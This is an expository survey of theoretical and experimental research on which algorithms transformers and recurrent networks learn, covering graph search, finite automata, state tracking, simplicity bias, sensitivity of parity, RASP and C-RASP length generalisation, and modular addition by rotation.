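Writing out a search step by step can keep every training example within a network's capacity, because each prediction covers only one step. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search this way. At each step, the search moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, and otherwise goes back to the previous node on the current path. One part of the second layer raises the scores of unvisited neighbours, and another raises the score of the previous node. The increase for unvisited neighbours grows twice as fast during training, so the network goes back only when the current node has no unvisited neighbours.

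Ma and Sojoudi trained a network on a single graph shape under every possible numbering of its nodes. They proved that the error still shrinks towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. In a test on 300 random graphs with 16 nodes, the trained network eventually chose a valid next step in all 64,325 search positions. But they fixed the first layer by hand, chose suitable starting weights and trained only part of the second layer. Saparov and colleagues trained whole networks, so their difficulties with larger graphs do not contradict the proof.

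Similar proofs exist for simpler tasks. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer trained on binary trees learns to find paths in unseen trees, where at most one path joins any two nodes. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied one-layer transformers that learn to copy another model, such as one that averages information over each node's neighbours in a fixed graph where all nodes have the same degree. In both cases, as in depth-first search, some setting of the network's weights fits the target on every training example, so no example rewards using a heuristic to fill a gap in the procedure.

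In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer network that can follow a chain of any length by writing down one node at a time. They rewarded it only for naming the correct final node. If enough training examples start near the end of the chain, the network learns to follow the edges and can then handle longer chains. They proved that if such examples become too rare, training on long chains makes almost no progress even after exponentially many steps.

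## Replacing a sequence of steps with a parallel calculation

Many procedures update a running state once for every symbol they read, as a program does when it tracks open brackets. A thousand symbols take a thousand updates, far more than a transformer has layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can often produce exactly the same states with very few layers by calculating in parallel. The parallel solutions that transformers learn in training are less reliable.

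### One symbol at a time

A finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, a set of input symbols, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. A lamp with a push-button is an automaton with two states, on and off. The symbol 1 means "press the button" and 0 means "do nothing". If the lamp starts off, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 turns it on, leaves it on, turns it off and turns it on again. The lamp is on exactly when the number of ones so far is odd, so this automaton computes parity. In general, the state after $t$ symbols is

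$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the symbol and $\delta$ is the rule.

A recurrent neural network works the same way. It keeps a vector, called the hidden state, and applies the same update to it at every symbol, so one set of weights can handle sequences of any length. A transformer could imitate this with one layer per update, but 100 symbols would then need 100 layers, and no fixed number of layers would be enough for every length.

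### Combining symbols in pairs

A transformer can avoid this limit by working with changes of state instead of states. In the lamp example, 1 is the function that swaps on and off, and 0 is the function that leaves the state alone. Two neighbouring symbols combine into a single function, whatever the lamp's current state. For example, "1, 1" leaves the state alone and "1, 0" swaps it. With eight symbols, the first layer can combine neighbours into four pairs, the second the pairs into two groups of four, and the third those groups into a single function for the whole string. Applying that function to the starting state gives the answer.

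For an automaton with $|Q|$ states and inputs of length $T$, Liu and colleagues proved that $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers are enough to output the correct state after every symbol. That is seven layers for 100 symbols and ten for 1,000. Each layer needs two attention heads, vectors of $2|Q|+2$ numbers and a feed-forward network of width $|Q|^2+|Q|$. (The construction in the proof actually uses $4|Q|^2+|Q|$ units, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

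### When a fixed number of layers is enough

A transformer needs only one layer to simulate the lamp. Attention can average all the symbols equally, which gives the proportion of ones and therefore their number, and the feed-forward network can then determine whether that number is odd or even. One layer is also enough for a memory unit, an automaton that stores the last value written to it, because attention can look up the most recent write.

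The Krohn–Rhodes theorem (1965) shows that simple parts like these can be combined to simulate any finite automaton, much as primes can be multiplied to give any whole number. The parts form a cascade, where each part receives the input and the states of the parts before it. Some parts are memory units, and the others are groups of reversible changes that cannot be broken down further. An automaton is solvable if the only groups it needs are counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps, as the lamp does after two presses.

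Liu and colleagues give the example of a car on a circular track with $n$ positions and two inputs, "advance" and "reverse direction". One counter tracks whether the number of reversals so far is odd or even, which gives the car's direction at each step. Each "advance" then becomes +1 or −1, and a second counter adds these up and takes the remainder after division by $n$. After "advance, advance, reverse, advance", the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The calculation has the same two stages however long the input is.

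For any solvable automaton, they proved that a transformer of depth $O(|Q|^2 \log |Q|)$ can output every state correctly, where $O$ means "up to a constant factor". The depth does not depend on $T$. The vectors and the attention layers have size $2^{O(|Q|\log|Q|)}$, and the feed-forward networks have width

$$|Q|^{O(2^{|Q|})} + 2^{O(|Q|\log|Q|)} \cdot T.$$

With five states, the first term of this width is about $2 \times 10^{22}$ even if the hidden constant is 1, so the theorem has little bearing on networks anyone could build. The width grows with $T$ because an ordinary feed-forward network has to store the remainder for every count that could occur.

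Some automata have much smaller solutions. To track a walker on a line of $n$ positions with a wall at each end, a transformer can find the last time the walker was at a wall and add up only the moves since then. If the network has an extra operation for taking a maximum, this takes two layers for any $n$ and $T$, with vectors of constant size, attention width $O(n)$ and feed-forward width $O(T)$.

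Automata that are not solvable probably have no constant-depth solution. Liu and colleagues proved that, for long enough inputs, no such solution exists with width polynomial in $T$ and numbers stored to $O(\log T)$ bits unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, which most experts doubt. Tracking a ball under one of five cups involves a non-solvable automaton if any shuffle can occur.

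### Another meaning of "shortcut"

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. This definition concerns speed, and their constructions give the right state for every string of the length they are built for. They are therefore not shortcuts in the sense used so far, and "parallel solution" is a clearer name for them. A trained network can still learn a parallel solution only partly, so that it works on common strings and fails on rare ones, in which case it has also learned a shortcut in the earlier sense.

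### What training finds

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. The training data were random strings of 100 symbols, labelled with the correct state after each symbol. The networks saw at most five million of the more than $10^{30}$ possible strings, so they could not have memorised the answers. The table shows the percentage of states the networks predicted correctly on new strings, first for the best of 20 runs and then for the median run.

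| Automaton | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of brackets, nested up to four deep | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Line with nine positions | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 / 83.0 | 100 / 80.9 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Reversible car with four positions | 98.0 / 63.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
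| Order of five shuffled objects | 11.8 / 11.0 | 19.7 / 16.5 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

For every automaton, the best run exceeded 99% accuracy at some depth. Seven layers are enough in theory for five shuffled objects, but no network with fewer than 13 layers reached 99% on that task. The gap between the best and median runs on parity shows how much the results depended on chance, even though these networks were given far more to learn from than the final answer. Transformers often fail to learn parity from the final answer alone.

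In networks that tracked a position on a line, Liu and colleagues found early attention heads that weighted all earlier moves equally, as a sum requires, and later heads that picked out the last visit to a wall. Both patterns match the two-layer construction, which is some evidence of how the networks worked, but they do not prove that the networks carried out the rest of the construction.

### Unfamiliar counts and longer strings

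A network that computes parity by counting ones has to convert each count to odd or even, and training may include too few examples of some counts. Liu and colleagues tested this using training strings of 40 symbols, half of them ones on average. Fewer than one such string in a million has 35 or more ones. The transformer's accuracy dropped sharply when they changed the proportion of ones in the test strings, and it was worse for counts further from those common in training. A recurrent network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), remained perfectly accurate.

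The network made more errors on low counts than on high ones, which counting alone does not explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network had also learned to associate counts with positions, because low counts in training mostly occur near the start of a string. Accuracy on low counts improved significantly when the researchers randomly shifted the position numbers during training, which supports this explanation.

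Transformers trained on strings of 40 symbols also became much less accurate on parity and brackets at lengths up to 128, while the LSTM again made no errors. Random position shifts only partly fixed this. Transformers lost accuracy when the training labels gave only some of the states for five shuffled objects, but the LSTM did not.

### Writing down each state

Liu and colleagues then trained a transformer to use a scratchpad, or chain of thought, where it writes down the state after each symbol and reads it back before predicting the next state. Each prediction then requires applying the automaton's rule only once.

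The scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer strings, because the network could still calculate in parallel from the original symbols instead of using the written states. Liu and colleagues therefore added a recency bias, which lowers the attention scores of distant positions. With both changes, the transformer matched the LSTM's perfect accuracy on unfamiliar proportions of ones and on longer strings.

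This gives up the speed advantage of the parallel solution, because the network has to generate $T$ states one after another. A parallel solution needs either a constant number of successive steps or a number that grows with $\log T$.

### Rare errors in remembering one bit

The same researchers next studied a single memory unit in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023). Each string in their task alternates between instructions and bits. "Write 0" stores a 0, "ignore 1" changes nothing, and after "read" the model must output the last bit written. A two-layer transformer can do this perfectly with suitable weights.

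In the 512-symbol training strings, about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". Apart from a few models whose training had not converged, the transformers made no errors on 26,508 reads from new strings of this kind. But they made occasional errors on sparse strings (98% "ignore") and dense ones (10%). One obvious difference is that long runs of "ignore" are far more common in sparse strings. A given stretch of 100 instructions has a 13% chance of being all "ignore" in a sparse string, compared with about two in ten billion at the training rate. As with the logic puzzles, every test string could in principle have occurred in training, but the test on 26,508 ordinary reads was too small to reveal these errors.

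An LSTM with 133,000 weights made no errors on either kind of string in any of 100 runs, after one-twentieth as much training.

One likely cause of the transformers' errors is that attention spreads over too many positions. Suppose the correct position scores 5 points above every other. It then receives a share of the attention equal to

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + m},$$

where $m$ is the number of other positions. The share is 75% with 50 other positions but only 23% with 500. This does not explain the errors on dense strings, where the last write is usually close by. Penalties that made attention more concentrated cut the errors by about a factor of ten, but the networks then sometimes attended confidently to an older write.

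Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers and found no change to the architecture or training method that reliably eliminated the errors. Training on a mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings worked far better than anything else they tried, but only 6 of 25 such runs had no detected errors. They suggest, but did not test, that similar failures cause some of the false statements large language models make about a text they have just read.

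### Evidence from inside transformers

We cannot tell from high accuracy whether a network tracks the state step by step or in parallel. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated this by examining the internals of language models they had trained to track the order of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements.

They first trained simple classifiers to read the current order from the vectors at each layer. The longest sequence whose result the classifiers could read doubled with each layer, as expected if the network combined rearrangements in pairs. If it had simulated one rearrangement per layer, that length would have grown by one at each layer.

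Li and colleagues also changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then replaced some of the network's internal vectors with those from the original sequence. If this restores the original answer, the network still depends on the information in those vectors. The results were again consistent with the network combining rearrangements in pairs, and they found no evidence that it simulates the sequence step by step.

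Some of the models also used parity as a heuristic. Every rearrangement is equivalent to an odd or an even number of swaps, so counting the odd rearrangements shows whether the final order is odd or even. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders. These models computed the parity in their early layers, with attention heads that focused on odd rearrangements, and found the rest of the answer by combining rearrangements in pairs. Changing only the order of the training examples could affect whether a model learned the heuristic.

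Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the training length, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. Models without the heuristic were generally more accurate on longer sequences. Models with it still got parity right at lengths where they already got the full order wrong. Models that were first trained to predict parity went on to adopt the heuristic, so training can influence which method a model learns. Li and colleagues caution that their tests can rule out methods but cannot prove that a network uses exactly the method that fits the results. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) lists as an open question under what conditions training favours algebraic solutions, like the two counters for the car, over step-by-step or pairwise ones.

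### A separate solution for each length

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues used more than 200,000 training runs to measure how many examples networks need to learn a task. For each task, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded. One task was parity on strings of up to 30 symbols. When the training data gave the correct state after every symbol, a six-layer transformer needed about 11,700 strings and an LSTM needed two. When the data gave only the final answer, the LSTM needed 54 strings, and the transformer failed even with the largest training set.

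To find out whether a network reuses what it learns at one length, they compared the examples needed to train a separate model for each length, $N_n$, with those needed to train one model on all lengths:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}.$$

A network that applies the same update at every length should have a $\kappa$ well above 1. The recurrent networks did, whether they were given only the final answer or the state after every symbol. Transformers had values around 1 or below. When they wrote out the intermediate sums while adding numbers modulo 5, $\kappa$ was 0.28, so one model for all lengths needed more than three times as many examples as separate models for each length combined.

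Writing out the steps greatly reduced the data that transformers needed, but it did not make them learn one procedure for all lengths. This agrees with the earlier finding that a scratchpad without a recency bias did not help with longer strings. Writing out the steps after reading the whole input made the task harder for recurrent networks, because they had to recall every symbol from a hidden state of fixed size. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the networks with a high $\kappa$ were also those that worked on strings longer than any in training.

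### Recurrent networks that miss the automaton

Recurrence does not guarantee success either. Many recent recurrent networks use linear updates, which let a computer process a whole sequence in parallel, but some of these updates cannot represent the task. A network could track the lamp by multiplying a number by −1 at every press, but a network that can only multiply by positive numbers cannot flip the sign. *M²RNN* (2026) describes a general result of this kind, which rules out parity for typical versions of the Mamba design. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that linear networks with more flexible updates clearly outperform transformers at tracking rearrangements of five objects, though their fixed-size state limits them on tasks that require recalling many details.

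Networks that can represent the automaton may still not learn it. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) cites experiments with three objects in which linear networks often failed to learn a solution that worked on longer sequences, even though suitable weights existed.

*The Automaton Underneath* (2026) traces one such failure to a term the network adds when it updates its hidden state. At each symbol, the network multiplies its hidden state by a matrix that depends on the symbol, then adds a term that depends on the symbol alone. The trained networks worked at the training length but failed beyond it. Setting the added term to zero, with no further training, gave exact answers on longer sequences in 18 of 20 runs across parity and rearrangements of four and five objects. The networks in those 18 runs had therefore learned the automaton, but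 the added term interfered with it. The added term cannot fully explain the failure in every design, because the paper notes that another network with such a term handles longer sequences of five-object rearrangements exactly.

Looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, are recurrent too. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that looping substantially improved state tracking on longer sequences, while making ordinary transformers larger did not help nearly as much. But the gain depended on how the input represented operations and positions, and accuracy still fell almost to chance on much longer sequences.

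## Why training prefers some functions to others

LSTMs learn parity easily and transformers do not, although both can represent it. The difference must come from which functions gradient descent finds easily in each network. These preferences also determine which solution a network learns when more than one fits the training data. Researchers have described the preferences in several ways and proved some of the descriptions for simplified cases.

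### The simplest cue wins

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could define a cue's simplicity by how few cuts a classifier needs to separate two classes. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, called coordinates. A linear coordinate is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates them. In a 7-slab coordinate, the classes alternate across seven bands, so a classifier needs six cuts.

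One dataset had a noisy linear coordinate, which can predict the label with at most 95% accuracy, and 49 slab coordinates, each of which determines the label perfectly. Small networks trained without the linear coordinate scored 100% on new examples. Networks trained with it scored between 94.0% and 94.9%. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the linear coordinate among the test examples, so they relied only on the linear coordinate, even though it was less predictive than any slab. These networks scored at least 98.4% on the training examples, which suggests that they memorised many of the noisy ones instead of using a slab.

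Shah and colleagues also proved a result about training itself, for a network with one hidden layer. In their simplified dataset, the first coordinate $x_1$ equals the label $y$, which is 1 or −1. The second coordinate $x_2$ is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 for the other, and the remaining coordinates are noise. Gradient descent learns large weights for the first coordinate and barely changes those for the second. The first training step shows why. When the initial weights are small and random, the gradient for each coordinate's weights is roughly proportional to the average of the label times the coordinate:

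$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_1] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y\,x_2] = 0.$$

The second average is zero because the values 1 and −1 cancel. By the time the network could start to use the second coordinate, the first coordinate already classifies the examples and little loss remains. In the graph networks, the gradient faded in a similar way, but this helped the algorithm instead of the heuristic. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition of simplicity bias and established that the same type of network has this bias.

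The bias also appears in larger networks. Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digits, although one could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Combining networks into an ensemble did not help, because none used the complex cues.

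### Cues that are easy to extract

A cue may be easy to use because it is simple or because it is large. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They mixed two cues into lists of 100 numbers. The core cue indicated the right label 90% of the time. The other was never more predictive, and usually less, but they multiplied it by a constant to make it more available.

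Even an ideal classifier uses both cues to some extent, so Hermann and colleagues measured a network's bias as how much more it relied on the available cue than the ideal classifier did. With a large enough multiplier, networks favoured the less predictive cue. At a multiplier of 64 and a predictivity of 85%, the bias grew with the number of layers.

Linear networks showed little bias. This makes sense because if an input is multiplied by 64, the best linear classifier can make the same predictions with a weight 64 times smaller. Hermann and colleagues also derived mathematically that very wide two-layer networks have the bias if they use ReLU but not if they are linear, though the derivation relies on several approximations.

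They also tested pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. When the circle was much larger, a standard image network favoured its colour even if the square's colour was more predictive. This could help explain why image classifiers rely on backgrounds, such as the grass around a cow. It may also explain why networks trained on logic puzzles use the number of rules, since attention can estimate a proportion in one step but a long proof takes many layers. The experiments described here did not test that explanation.

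### Parity and sensitivity

For functions of bit strings, Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a different measure of difficulty. The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of single-bit changes that flip the answer. For parity on three bits, every change flips the answer, so the sensitivity is always 3. Majority, which asks whether most of the bits are ones, is less sensitive. No single change affects the majority in 000 or 111. In each of the other six strings, two changes do: 110, for example, loses its majority of ones if either 1 becomes a 0. The average sensitivity of majority is therefore

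$$\frac{2 \cdot 0 + 6 \cdot 2}{8} = 1.5.$$

The gap widens as strings get longer. Majority's average sensitivity grows only with the square root of the length, so at 101 bits it is about 8, while parity's is 101. A function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at every length.

High sensitivity is a problem for attention because attention averages. If a transformer averages $n$ bits equally, changing one of them moves the average by an amount proportional to $1/n$, and the network has to magnify this tiny difference into the opposite answer. It can do so with large weights or through layer normalisation, a standard step that divides each vector by the spread of its entries. When the entries are almost equal, the network divides by a number close to zero and small differences become large. Hahn and Rofin proved that for an average sensitivity of $s_n$ on strings of length $n$,

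$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[B^2] \ \ge\ \frac{s_n}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

Here $B$ measures the magnification from layer normalisation, $C$ depends on the size of the weights, and $H$ is the number of attention heads. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, so longer strings require larger weights or more magnification. For majority it shrinks, so the theorem requires neither.

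Magnification also makes the solution fragile. Suppose we move the weights $\theta$ a tiny distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$. For a transformer $T$ that outputs 1 or −1, with $L$ layers and vectors of length $d > 12L$, Hahn and Rofin proved that

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\, \liminf_{n \to \infty}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x))^2\big] \ \ge\ \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{s_n}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

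The last term is negligible for wide networks. For parity, $s_n/n$ is 1, so however small the change to the weights, the average squared error on long enough strings is about 1 or more. This is no better than always outputting 0, halfway between the two answers. The weights that compute parity on long strings therefore lie in a sharp minimum, a point of low loss surrounded by much higher loss. For majority, $s_n/n$ goes to zero, and the theorem does not imply a sharp minimum.

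Experiments agree with this. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and kept the runs that succeeded. The minima for parity became sharper as the strings got longer, while those for majority were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little. On parity with 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly during training, and the sharpness jumped at the same moment. (This differs from grokking, where accuracy on new examples rises long after a network has fitted its training data.)

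Transformers also favour low-sensitivity functions when more than one function fits the training data. Hahn and Rofin took random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The networks' answers on all 1,024 strings were less sensitive than the true function, especially with fewer training strings. Networks trained to reproduce these answers also had flatter minima than networks trained on the true function.

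The theorem describes the parameters near a solution, and Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that they did not analyse how training gets there. The conclusion that sharp minima are hard to find also depends on the observation that gradient descent tends towards flat ones. The theorem applies only to very long inputs and to encoders, which are transformers where every position can attend to every other. It therefore cannot explain why the four-layer transformer described earlier failed to learn parity on eight bits, when some of Hahn and Rofin's networks learned it on 30.

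It helps explain why networks that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones, since a slight error in the weights may do no harm until the strings are long enough. It also explains why writing out the running parity in a scratchpad helps. Each step then depends only on the previous parity and the next bit, so its sensitivity is 2 at any length. With the scratchpad, the minima stayed flat even at about 300 bits.

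### Procedures with short programs

Sensitivity does not fully explain length generalisation, the ability to solve longer instances than any seen in training. Copying a string involves no sensitive yes-or-no decision, yet transformers learn to copy some kinds of longer strings and not others. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that length generalisation depends on whether the task has a short program in a language designed around the transformer.

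The language, RASP, has operations that apply a function to each symbol separately and operations that gather information from other positions, as attention does. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou and colleagues' version, RASP-L, removes operations that a transformer could represent but not easily learn. A RASP-L program can, for example, compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't halve a position number.

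They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- One transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only in training.

Copying shows how the conjecture works. If all the symbols in a string are different, as in "a c d b", a program can copy it by finding the symbol it last output in the original string and outputting the one that follows. This works at any length, and transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. If the string contains only two different symbols, the last one output appears many times, so the program would need position arithmetic that RASP-L forbids. Transformers trained on these strings failed at longer lengths, although a person would find both tasks equally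 easy.

A counting task shows why the third condition matters. Given 2 and 5, the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5. Networks trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100, but they did not generalise when all the training sequences had the same length. In that case, a program that always stops at the same place would also fit the data.

Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour, and do not claim that trained networks contain the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations together and training may not find the short one. RASP-L also lacks a complete formal definition, so when nobody has found a program for a task, it is hard to prove that none exists.

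### Programs that count

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a language precise enough for proofs. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them. The program for majority, for example, only checks whether there are more ones than zeros. An extended version of the language can also check whether another symbol is a fixed distance away and where a position falls in a repeating cycle, such as odd and even.

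The extended version is meant to match transformers with learned position encodings, and the basic version those with none. This leads to different predictions for tasks that look alike:

| Task | Basic program | Extended program |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more ones than zeros? | Yes | Yes |
| Does a string of only a's have an even length? | No | Yes |
| Is the number of ones even? | No | No |
| Ignoring every "e", is the last symbol a "b"? | No | No |

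In the second and third tasks, the network must decide whether a number is even. In the second, the number is the last symbol's position, so a network that can distinguish odd from even positions can solve it. In the third, zeros can appear anywhere among the ones, so the position does not help. The fourth task is a simple form of the one-bit memory task on which transformers made rare errors.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They gave each input a random starting position, so that training also covered the encodings for later positions. Of the 17 languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), 13 have an extended program and four provably do not. Transformers with position encodings generalised to the longer inputs on the 13 but failed on the other four. Transformers without them succeeded wherever a basic program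 exists. The predictions also matched the results on eight other tasks, including both versions of copying.

### A guarantee for an ideal learner

Huang and colleagues also proved that a C-RASP program guarantees length generalisation for an idealised learner. For each maximum length $n$, the learner considers all transformers that give the right output for every input of length up to $n/2$, and picks one whose complexity is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible. Complexity here increases with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of position-based attention. Once $n$ exceeds some length $N_0$, every transformer the learner picks is guaranteed to be correct on inputs up to length $n$.

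The proof works by elimination. If a C-RASP program solves the task, its complexity is fixed, so the learner never needs a solution much more complex than that program. Only finitely many procedures fall below this limit, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these mistakes, only correct procedures remain.

For some tasks, no solution of fixed complexity exists. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the transformers their theorem covers, only about $\log N$ bits of information can pass from the first half of an input to the second, where $N$ is the length of each half. Copying an arbitrary string of $N$ zeros and ones requires $N$ bits, so the solution has to become more complex as the string gets longer.

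These theorems describe the optimal solutions for a learner that sees every input up to a given length, fits them all exactly and minimises a penalty that ordinary training does not include. Experiments have found that the theory also predicts the behaviour of networks trained by gradient descent.

### Later tests of the theory

The strongest support comes from *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026), which gives an exact test for whether the basic form of C-RASP can recognise the strings that a given finite automaton accepts. The test runs in polynomial time in the number of different effects that strings can have on the automaton's states. The researchers applied it to 125 languages and trained transformers without position encodings on strings of up to 50 symbols. On longer strings, up to 500 symbols, accuracy stayed almost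 perfect for the languages that passed the test but fell rapidly for those that failed.

The test separates languages that look almost the same. One consists of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order, and another of "ab" and "aabb". The height is the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. In the first language, every descent below zero must reach −2 exactly once, and a program can check this by comparing how many b's have led to height −1 with how many have led to −2. In the second language, a rise may stop at 1 or go on to 2, so the corresponding counts can differ by any amount. The counts therefore don't show whether the current rise has already reached 2, and a program needs that information to reject "aababb". Only the first language has a C-RASP program, and transformers generalised much better on it than on the second.

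However, Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose the network settings that did best on the longest strings, and their main results show the best run for each language. Their experiment therefore shows that training can find good solutions, but typical runs may do worse. There is also a C-RASP program for nesting with one kind of bracket, yet almost none of the runs by Altabaa and colleagues worked at every length tested.

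In theory, a transformer can carry out any computation by writing out its steps in a chain of thought. But *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proved that, with a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings, the guarantee of length generalisation covers only problems in TC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits can solve by counting. Tracking five shuffled objects is probably outside this class.

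The format of the intermediate steps affects whether a transformer learns a parity procedure that works on longer inputs. Kraus and colleagues trained transformers to write "even, odd, even, odd" and so on, stopping after one more word than there were ones in the input. For 1101, which has three ones, the transformer writes four words, and the last is "odd". Each step only compares two counts, so the procedure has a C-RASP program. Their best networks, trained on lengths up to 30, still worked at length 60, while networks trained with an ordinary format failed.

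Changing the architecture also changes which functions training prefers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) studied copying, parity and addition, which have no known RASP-L program. It reports better length generalisation than its baseline methods when a transformer repeats the same layers more times for harder problems.

### From ideal learners to gradient descent

Huang and colleagues' theorem does not give the value of $N_0$, the length beyond which the learner succeeds. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no general method can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of the program. This is true even of programs that count the positions meeting a condition that itself depends on counts. Two such programs can agree on every string up to an enormous length and then differ. A method for calculating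 a sufficient length could also be used to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

This is the worst case over all programs of a given size, and simple tasks can be much easier. For programs with a single level of counting, such as majority, the sufficient string length is proportional to the square of the largest constant in the program. If a transformer also rounds the numbers inside attention to a fixed precision, the sufficient length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and some programs require strings that long.

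These results assume a learner that fits every training string perfectly. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) instead bounds the number of examples a transformer needs to learn a given C-RASP program, but notes a lack of experiments on how the shape of the loss affects length generalisation.

Proofs about gradient descent itself cover much simpler cases. Zhang and colleagues proved that when a one-layer transformer learns to imitate another model, its excess loss after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. But attention in their network depends only on positions, so it could not find an earlier copy of a symbol, as the copying program does. Their proof also assumes that the inputs are random Gaussian numbers and that each step uses the average over unlimited data.

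Kraus and colleagues cite a proof by Huang, Wen and others that is closer to the tasks in this section. It shows that gradient descent can learn to track rearrangements step by step, and to keep doing so on longer sequences, provided that every step has its own identifier. Longer sequences therefore need more identifiers.

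## Arithmetic and composition: rules, memorised pieces and heuristics

A network that fails on longer inputs has not learned the intended procedure, but the failure does not show what it learned instead. Researchers have investigated this for arithmetic by examining and altering networks' internals, and by withholding chosen problems from training. Some small transformers calculate by an exact method. The language models of 2023 and 2024 relied heavily on fragments familiar from training and on narrow rules. Researchers know less about how newer models calculate.

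### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

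The network eventually learned a method that works like turning a dial. To add 5 and 4 and find the remainder after division by 7, the dial turns by five sevenths of a full circle, then by another four sevenths. A full turn brings the dial back to its starting point, so it ends up two sevenths of the way round, which corresponds to the remainder, 2.

The network represents each direction by its cosine and sine. For a dial that turns by an angle $w$ for every unit, it combines the two numbers $a$ and $b$ using the standard identities

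$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. With a single dial that turns by 1/113 of a circle per unit, the correct answer would score 1 and an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network uses five faster dials, which turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far per unit. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

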